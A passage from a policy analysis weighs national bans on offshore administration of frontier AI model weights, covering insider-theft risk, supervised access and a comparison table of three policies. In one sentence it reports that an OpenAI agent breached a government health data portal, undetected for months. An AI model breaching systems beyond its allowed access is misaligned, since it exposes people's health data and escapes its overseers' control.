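A developer is most likely to need a foreign supplier for the first two tasks. Its own researchers usually do the work that involves reading weights. A broad ban on offshore access would therefore exclude many suppliers that don't need the weights, while a ban only on offshore access to weights would mainly affect the developer's own foreign offices.

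Administrators who don't need the weights may still be able to reach them. As in the night-time storage repair, hardware access is much safer if the machine only ever holds encrypted files.

CyberCX's proposal may suit AI better than electricity. A substation may have only one relay of a particular type, but a large cluster has thousands of nearly identical servers. Staff can reproduce a fault on a spare server that has never held weights, let the foreign expert work on it, and then apply the repair to the cluster themselves. This would fail for a fault that appears only when thousands of machines work together, and the developer would still need to keep the spare server isolated.

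The last row of the table should have the strictest rule, because a ban covering only the people who currently read weights would miss the person who decides who can read them.

### A developer with offices in several countries

Suppose a developer has offices in San Francisco, London and Sydney, and keeps a copy of the same model on a cluster in each country. Six administrators, two in each office, can cover all three clusters by passing the work between time zones. If every country required local administration, each cluster would need its own team of at least five to cover nights and holidays, so the developer would have at least 15 administrators instead of six.

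All three clusters hold the same weights, so an attacker needs only one corrupt administrator at any of them. If each administrator has a 0.1% chance per year of coming under an attacker's control, the chance that at least one does rises from 0.6% to 1.5%. National bans could therefore make the weights easier to steal, even if each ban removed some foreign access. Governments could avoid this by letting the same small team cover several countries. NCC Group suggests that Australia develop "shared sovereign" services with allies such as the Five Eyes, its intelligence partnership with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. That would reduce the duplication but require each country to trust the others' vetting.

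An Australian ban would also stop a US developer's headquarters staff from administering the Australian copy of a model they built, even though they can already access other copies. The ban could still make the Australian service more resilient, because local staff would be able to run it if the connection to the United States failed. But the developer might respond by keeping the weights out of Australia and serving Australian customers from abroad, which would leave Australia with less control than before.

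A sudden ban would be worse. The June 2026 directive led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone. A developer that had to replace its foreign administrators would need time to recruit local staff and transfer knowledge to them.

The Australian government may soon have to take a position on offshore administration. In November 2026 it announced plans for binding security rules on companies that develop frontier AI, the most advanced models. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the announcement came after an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, which the government learned about only months later. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) says that companies would have to maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment. No draft law exists yet,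 and the announced duties do not specify where administrators may work.

### Three policies compared

A government could ban all offshore administration, ban it except in cases agreed beforehand, or allow it whenever a qualified person supervises the session.

| Policy | Risk | Cost | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | Removes declared access from abroad; leaves disguised access and may delay repairs | Highest, because every task needs local staff at all hours | Any foreign session is a breach, but people can fake their location |
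| Ban with agreed exceptions | Depends on how many exceptions there are and how much each allows | Local staff for normal work, plus the time to negotiate exceptions | An auditor can compare each foreign session with a written exception |
| Supervised access | Keeps a route open and relies on the supervisor | Lowest for foreign suppliers; the developer needs skilled supervisors | Hardest, because the auditor must judge whether supervisors understood the work |

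Under a full ban, engineers can block connections from abroad by default, so nobody on call has to decide whether a particular foreign session is acceptable. The table may understate this practical advantage. But when an outage costs $30,000 an hour and the only expert is in Munich, managers may look for a way around the rule, such as having the expert dictate commands over the phone to someone local. That would recreate the digital escort arrangement without the logs.

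Supervised access fails less visibly than a ban. Repairs continue and customers are satisfied, so a company may not notice that its supervisors, like Microsoft's escorts, are approving commands they do not understand. Supervision can work for routine diagnosis, but it is a poor way to protect model weights, because someone needs to copy them only once.

The two-person calculation and the list of tasks point towards different rules for different kinds of access. A ban with very few exceptions is justified for reading weights, managing keys and controlling administrator accounts, since outside suppliers rarely need these powers. Exceptions could cover named researchers in an allied country who work through software that prevents copying. For hardware faults, supervised access to machines without readable weights gives the developer most of the benefit of foreign expertise at much lower risk.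 A ban on both kinds of access would be easier to defend for a military system, or for a site whose only foreign supplier is controlled by a hostile state.

Dividing access this way is harder to audit than a full ban. The auditor has to test whether someone with permission to diagnose hardware could use it to reach the weights, which a list of job titles will not show. NCC Group advises companies bringing access back onshore to start by mapping every route an offshore supplier can use, along with the tools and people they depend on. That map would also help the auditor, and a regulator could require it from developers now, while still deciding which routes to close.
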